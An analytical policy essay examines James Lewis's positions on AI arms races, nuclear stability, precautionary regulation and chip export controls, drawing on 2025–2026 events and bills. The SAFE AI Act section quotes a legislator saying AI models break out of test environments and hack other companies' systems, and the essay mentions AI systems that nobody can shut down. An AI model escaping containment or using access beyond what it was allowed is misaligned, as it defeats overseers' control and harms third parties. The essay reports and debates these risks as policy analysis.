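The government then intervened in model releases. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes that on 2 June Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful new models for voluntary review 30 days before release. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that within days of the order, the Commerce Department had made Anthropic take a model offline, and that about two weeks later OpenAI had to limit a new model to customers approved by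 the department's export-control bureau.

Part of this story fits Lewis's view well. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, which then had to look for other suppliers, whereas a navy in 1906 did not need its shipyard's permission to fire its guns. Two states stockpiling weapons would not have this problem. In *A retired general's warning*, the retired general Dees (2026) complains that a few private firms hold an effective veto over military uses of AI. He does call the competition an arms race, and he wants Washington to develop open models that it controls. Anthropic's reason for refusing also resembles Lewis's doubts about killer robots.

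The rest of the story is hard to reconcile with his essay. Mythos is a commercial product that is also much like a weapon, without being converted into one, since a bank and an attacker would both use it to find the same flaw. For this one purpose, there are few steps between the software and the military outcome. The government also treated AI differently from how governments usually treat accounting software. It punished a supplier for refusing, reportedly kept using that supplier's best model, and began to decide who else could have the newest models.

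### Ferguson's two races and Graylin's none

Ferguson sees "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He thinks only money and physical limits, such as electricity and chip factories, now hold either back. He compares the situation to the nuclear competition of the late 1950s and early 1960s, and wants the two governments to move quickly to a détente based on AI arms control. He argues that less rivalry between the states would also give the companies less reason to behave recklessly.

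Like Lewis, Graylin rejects the idea of a race, but while Lewis objects that AI isn't a weapon, Graylin argues that the United States and China have different goals. Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley believe that whoever first builds AI as capable as a person will soon have an unbeatable advantage, so they spend, by his estimate, over a trillion dollars a year. China spends $50 billion to $80 billion and wants AI that is good enough for most of its industry within four or five years. As evidence, he points to Beijing's refusal to buy American chips that were better than its own.

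If Graylin is right about China, the United States could slow down without losing anything that China is trying to win. The race could still be real, because a country can race against an opponent it has misjudged, as the missile gap showed. A belief about the race has already changed American policy, whatever Beijing was doing. In Ferguson's example, Trump postponed an earlier version of the order on AI review in May 2026, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that.

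By Lewis's definition, then, there is no arms race, or at most the beginnings of one. The definition is too narrow to be very reassuring. People worry about arms races mainly because rivals take risks they would otherwise avoid, and that can happen with software as well as with battleships. Ferguson's remedy also faces the difficulty that, as Lewis says in his essay, neither side is willing to enter security negotiations. Trump and Xi did discuss AI safety guardrails in Beijing in May 2026, so the two sides are not entirely unwilling.

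### Nuclear stability

Lewis has said very little about how AI affects strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear-armed rivals deter each other and none gains by striking first or escalating. He treats nuclear weapons as the one existential technology, complains that debates about AI are "an imperfect retread" of nuclear ones, and says the Doomsday Clock has wrongly predicted imminent destruction since 1947. None of these comments cover what happens when a nuclear power puts AI into its warning or command systems.

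Other writers have described several ways AI could undermine strategic stability. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz discusses how leaders may fear losing before they can make a considered decision if AI speeds up conventional war. They may then plan to launch nuclear weapons as soon as a warning arrives, or authorise local commanders in advance to use them. Lewis argues for automating air defence because people are too slow. The same reasoning creates pressure to speed up nuclear decisions, where a mistake would do far more harm.

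People may also trust a machine too much. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a malfunction. Horowitz worries that an officer with a more impressive system would be less inclined to doubt it. Such a system would have to learn from simulations, because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks. Klare and Liang add that software trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one, and that an enemy could tamper with the training data. A similar error occurred in air defence in March 2003, when an American Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile and its battery shot the aircraft down, killing the crew of two.

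Military AI could also weaken deterrence, which depends on each side having a second-strike capability, or forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. Swarms of drones, with software that combines their sensor data, could make mobile missile launchers much easier to find. A country that feared for its launchers might put more warheads on alert. Klare and Liang also point out that conventional and nuclear forces share some command systems. Software that proposes targets in a conventional war could recommend striking a communications site without accounting for the enemy's need to use it for nuclear orders too, and the enemy might mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack.

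Horowitz doubts that all this is likely, because generals want systems that work and leaders don't want to give away control over nuclear use. He expects a country to take fewer risks with AI the more confident it is that its forces would survive a first strike. That is more reassuring about the United States than about a state with a small or exposed arsenal. He also says there is too little evidence to settle the matter, because so few of these systems exist yet.

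In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no means of verification, but it was a rare agreement between the two governments on military AI. It fits Lewis's view that humans will decide what the algorithms do. However, a person could still make the decision by trusting wrong information from a machine. To address this danger, Klare and Liang propose keeping warning systems separate from the systems that authorise a launch, so that a person has to carry the information from one to the other.

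### Intelligence and cyber operations

Lewis has written hardly anything on AI in intelligence work. His former colleague Brian Katz wrote a CSIS brief on the subject, *The Intelligence Edge*. Lewis has also written little on AI in cyber operations, which is more surprising because cyber defence is his main field. His March 2026 CSIS report, *Active Cyber Defense in the Korean Context*, does not discuss AI.

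Lewis's view of cyber conflict matters for a model like Mythos. He advises South Korea to go beyond guarding its networks by attacking North Korean hackers' servers and tools and seizing their stolen cryptocurrency. He calls this "primarily an intelligence battle" because it requires knowing who the attackers are and what they depend on. He thinks the fear of escalation is overstated. In some thirty years of cyberattacks, he writes, no incident has escalated into a larger conflict, and no cyber action has caused casualties.

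His explanation is that states use cyberattacks to avoid open war, so they stay below the level of damage that would count as a use of force. If that is right, better hacking software need not make states more reckless, because they would still fear the response. But it would let them do more below that level, and could make it easier to do serious damage by accident. The explanation applies only to attackers who fear retaliation. Graylin, who spent years in cybersecurity, worries less about governments than about hackers and terrorists with powerful models, because terrorists don't fear retaliation and some may want it.

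## Which government rules he supports and opposes

In *Who's Leaving Whom in the Dust?*, a 2022 CSIS essay, Lewis calls technology regulation "inevitable and necessary". He particularly wants privacy rules, because companies collect and resell personal data in ways that customers can't see and rarely benefit from. He opposes precautionary rules, which are based on predicted rather than observed harm.

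### The cost of acting early

In *A Real Risk*, his 2024 essay for CSIS, Lewis argues that governments underestimate how easily they can stifle innovation. New products need people who are unusually willing to take risks, and each new obstacle deters some of them. Even if officials promise to respect innovation, investors still have to guess what the regulator will do. Small, new companies suffer most. (A compliance cost of $500,000 a year would be negligible for a company with $100 billion in revenue, but it would take a quarter of the cash of a startup with $2 million in the bank.) Regulation of a real harm at least gives the public some protection, but Lewis calls the burden unreasonable when the harm is hypothetical.

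Lewis judges how regulation affects innovation by comparing Europe with the United States, because nobody can count the products that a rule kept people from inventing. In his 2022 essay, he counts more than 400 American "unicorns" (startups valued at a billion dollars or more) and 132 in the European Union. He also writes that the American economy grew by 19% between 2008 and 2018, while Europe's grew by a little over 11%. He blames the gap on the EU's decision in the 1990s to regulate the technology industry. He thinks this matters for security too, because growth pays for armies and privacy law doesn't deter hostile states.

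The growth figures don't show that regulation caused the gap. Most of the gap disappears when growth is measured per person, because the American population grew by about 7% over that decade and the EU's by about 2%. Growth per person was roughly 11% in the United States and 9% in the EU. The EU also went through the euro debt crisis during those years, which had nothing to do with internet rules. Lewis concedes that European attitudes to risk, rigid labour and financial markets and the EU's unwieldy government contributed. He still gives regulation "a central part", but he has no way of separating its effect from the others.

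His unicorn figures have a similar problem. He counts 94 in Israel, about eight times as many per person as in the United States. Yet Israel's privacy law is close enough to the EU's that the European Commission has let personal data flow there freely since 2011. Something other than light privacy rules must explain much of Israel's success.

Lewis is also careless with some of his numbers. He says the four largest American companies are all under 25 years old, but Apple and Microsoft date from the 1970s. In *A Real Risk* he says regulation held French and German growth to a quarter of the American and Chinese rate. That fits badly with his own figures of 19% and 11%, and it can't be right for both the United States and China, because China grew several times as fast.

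Better evidence comes from a study that followed one market, Google's app store, before and after the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. The economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found that the law drove out about a third of the apps and that launches of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps were presumably of little value, but this is the kind of damage Lewis describes.

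Companies were already harvesting personal data when the EU wrote its privacy laws, so those laws were not precautionary. Lewis agrees that the practice needed regulating. His European evidence therefore supports a warning about badly designed rules of any kind, but it doesn't show that rules against predicted harms do worse than rules against observed ones.

### When the first harm can't be undone

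The most serious objection to Lewis's test is that waiting for observed harm before making a rule would work worst against the largest harms. Waiting makes sense if people can learn from the first accident. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and manufacturers changed how they built aircraft. But if the first accident could be an engineered pandemic, or an AI system that nobody can shut down, people may have no chance to apply the lesson.

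*A Real Risk* doesn't answer the objection directly, but it suggests two replies. The first is that lost benefits are also harms, and may last. Lewis warns that the new AI rules could lock Europe out of further growth. That harm is real, but a country can recover from ten poor years and not from extinction. The better reply is that people are bad at predicting technology, so a rule written in advance will probably address the wrong danger. This is a strong argument against detailed rules, but a much weaker one against testing models, reporting incidents and keeping the power to stop a system, since none of these requires an accurate forecast of what will go wrong.

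Lewis also supports some precaution in practice. In CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, probably from 2023, he backs controls on technology for missiles and weapons of mass destruction because they slow down Iran and North Korea. The case for these controls doesn't depend on North Korea using the weapons first. He could reply that people know exactly what a missile does, whereas the danger from AI is speculative. But then he would be judging a danger by how well people understand it and how bad it would be, not only by whether anyone has observed it yet. His later concession about biological weapons makes at least one AI danger more like the danger from missiles.

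### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is useful for applying his test because its sponsors cite events that have already happened. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

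By early December the outline had become a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of three serious bills on frontier AI. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block dangerous ones. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

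Some of the outline's measures pass Lewis's test that rules should rest on observed harm. Mandatory incident reporting does, because without it the public learns only what companies choose to disclose. Liability does too, since a developer pays only after its model has hurt someone. Testing before release passes in part. A standard for keeping models inside their test environments would address a problem that has already occurred, while a standard for refusing to help design a pathogen would mostly address a predicted one.

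The power to limit the growth of AI capabilities clearly fails Lewis's test. Faster improvement has not itself injured anyone, and the provision is meant for a case the test rules out, where harm comes too quickly for lawmakers to respond.

His worry about small firms applies less here, because few companies that build frontier models are small. Startups that build products on those models could still have to wait longer for them, and they might face different rules in different states, since the draft lets states set stricter ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would be harder for Lewis to accept, because it requires government approval before any advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and is probably the closest of the three to his view.

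A recent case counts against the speculation, which Lewis repeats, that leading companies want regulation to burden their competitors. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. He considers it much weaker than an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

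Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, though the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. Scores on the Remote Labor Index jumped in less than 18 months. If Congress waited for a serious harm before it began work, the rules would take effect long after the models that caused the harm had appeared.

### Four lessons from export controls

Lewis has worked on export controls, and his advice about them is more specific. His main recommendation in the CSIS essay on the subject is to "export chips to China, but not their production technology," which he supports with four cases.

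In the 1980s a Japanese firm sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped it build quieter submarines. Washington responded with very tight controls on American toolmakers, which Lewis says put most of them out of business. This is his weakest example, because Japanese competitors had taken much of the American market before the scandal became public in 1987. It also supports the second half of his rule better than the first, since it shows how much harm a single sale of production equipment can do.

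The satellite case is stronger. China learned to improve its rockets by launching American satellites, so the United States blocked exports of satellites and their parts. European manufacturers, who were not the target, then developed their own suppliers to avoid American licences, and American firms lost customers for good. (Lewis adds that China now launches more satellites than the United States, which was wrong even then, because of SpaceX's Starlink.)

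Lewis writes that foreign companies were displacing American ones in encryption until Washington dropped most of its controls in 1999. His last case is computer processors, where officials in the early 2000s talked of keeping China "two generations behind". But manufacturers made chips in the billions, and buyers could often use older ones instead. Lewis thinks the attempt mainly encouraged China to build its own industry.

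He finds the same mechanism in all four. A country that can't buy a product funds a replacement, which is worse at first but has guaranteed customers, whose money pays for improvements. Meanwhile, the American supplier loses revenue that would have paid for research, and it may never win the customers back. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* makes the same argument about AI chips, the advanced processors that companies use to train and run AI models.

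Gregory Allen, who advises CSIS on AI, replies that China often builds substitutes whether or not other countries restrict its access to the originals. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, he notes that the United States put no export controls on equipment for making solar cells, yet China came to dominate both the cells and the equipment. Tesla trained Chinese suppliers who now supply its rivals. Allen also argues that if the United States sold China its nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own.

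Lewis would refuse to sell the submarines too, since he supports the ban on arms sales to China. But the example shows that selling a product doesn't always discourage a rival from learning to make it. Allen accepts part of Lewis's case. American action against the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 alarmed Chinese leaders, and the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory soon had more than 800 people working to remove American technology from its supply chain, before any significant controls applied to it. But Allen argues that wanting a substitute doesn't mean being able to make one. The time it takes to build a substitute is therefore crucial, and is the best reason for treating chips and chipmaking equipment differently.

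### An H200 and a lithography machine

The H200 is a powerful AI chip from the American company Nvidia, though no longer its best. Under Lewis's rule, the United States should let Nvidia sell it to China, so that Nvidia earns the money and Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei lose customers. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) similarly argued that the American ban had given China exactly what it wanted.

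In January 2026, Washington tried a version of this with a rule that let the Commerce Department approve H200 exports to China case by case, up to half the volume sold to American customers. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that limit at about 890,000 chips. IAPS expected the chips to give Chinese frontier AI a serious boost.

Most of the H200s had not reached the Chinese mainland by November because Beijing held them up. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries were small and that Chinese-made chips were taking over the market. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) carried a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion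 of H200s and related chips to China in the previous quarter, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

Lewis was right that Chinese companies would rather buy American chips. But his rule depends on their being free to choose, and in 2026 their government was limiting what they could buy. He could fairly answer that Beijing learned to do this from years of American controls. Even so, lifting the controls now brings much less of the benefit he expected.

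Lewis would withhold lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Selling an H200 gives the buyer one chip, while a lithography machine can help make chips for many years. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. According to Allen, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered one in 2018 but never received it, and has been stuck for years at a level that the world's leading chipmakers reached that same year.

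Older machines are a harder case for the rule. They use deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength, but a factory can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, at higher cost and with more defects. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that China has several hundred of these machines, almost certainly enough to print millions of high-end AI chip components in 2026. Lewis's phrase "production technology" leaves unclear whether he would also block older machines, spare parts and repairs. Blocking them would hurt more bystanders. CEPA's *US Chips and China* defends the licence that lets the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC send American equipment to its factories in China, partly because carmakers and other manufacturers depend on the chips made there.

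Equipment controls may cost sellers less than Lewis's reasoning would suggest. Allen quotes ASML's chief financial officer, who said the company forecasts sales from worldwide demand for wafers, wherever the factories are. If chipmakers in China can't buy an advanced machine, chipmakers in Taiwan or Arizona probably will.

### Is there a chokepoint?

In *AI and Arms Races*, for CEPA, Lewis writes that AI has no "chokepoint", a supply that one side controls and can deny to the other. AI needs mathematics, programming skill and data as well as hardware. A country with slower chips can compensate by combining more of them or writing better software. Yet in the export-control essay, he says blocking chipmaking equipment has "set China back years".

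The two claims are compatible if the controls delay China without stopping it. ASML's best machines are then a chokepoint for making advanced chips, but not for AI as a whole. His workaround of combining slower chips makes this explanation less convincing, because it requires more chips and the equipment controls limit how many China can make. If a Chinese chip performs 60% as well as an American one, a data centre needs about 1.7 times as many for the same work, even before any losses from connecting them. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that American restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same result. Combining slower chips is therefore a good way around a ban on the best chips, but it does not work well when chips in general are scarce.

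Allen believes computing power is almost certainly the United States' largest single advantage over China in AI. He thinks that without the controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been Chinese. He quotes Liang as saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". As an executive with an interest in ending the bans, Liang might exaggerate, but he would probably also say this if the bans did hurt.

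Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls probably won't slow China much, citing widespread smuggling, more efficient algorithms, and the growing importance of getting AI into everyday use, for which small models are often enough. It proposes adding limits on who can use powerful models and rent computing power. An article in Lawfare goes further and says that the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed during three years of controls. It reports that Chinese models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But cheap models attract customers even when they aren't the best, and the figure can't show what China would have built with unlimited American chips.

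More efficient methods also help both sides. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given model, a laboratory with ten times as many chips can use it too and keeps its tenfold advantage. But the smaller laboratory can then afford to build last year's frontier model. Lewis is therefore right that hardware controls can't keep any particular ability out of China for long, but Allen has the better case that they can help to preserve a lead for a while. The value of that lead depends on how much can happen in the years it lasts.

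### Chip policy since 2025

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the widest of the American chip controls. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Lewis welcomed this in his June interview with NTD, saying that restrictions on American chips and models would drive other countries to China's. He also thought the new deals to build data centres in the Gulf would put the United States ahead.

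He agreed less with the administration on China. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which he praised in a CSIS commentary, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, as he would want. But David Feith of the Hudson Institute notes that it also called for denying advanced AI computing power to foreign adversaries. The January 2026 rule on the H200 moved towards Lewis's position, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the rule "strategically incoherent and unenforceable".

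Policy has since moved away from his position again. Chinese companies can rent American chips in other countries without importing any, and Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* describes a Shanghai startup that used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through an arrangement in Indonesia. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to apply export controls to such rentals.

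The Commerce Department then issued its own rule, in force since 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, which is small for a modern data centre. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule but adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. If Lewis's prediction about the Diffusion Rule is right, some data centres in these five countries will now start buying from Huawei.
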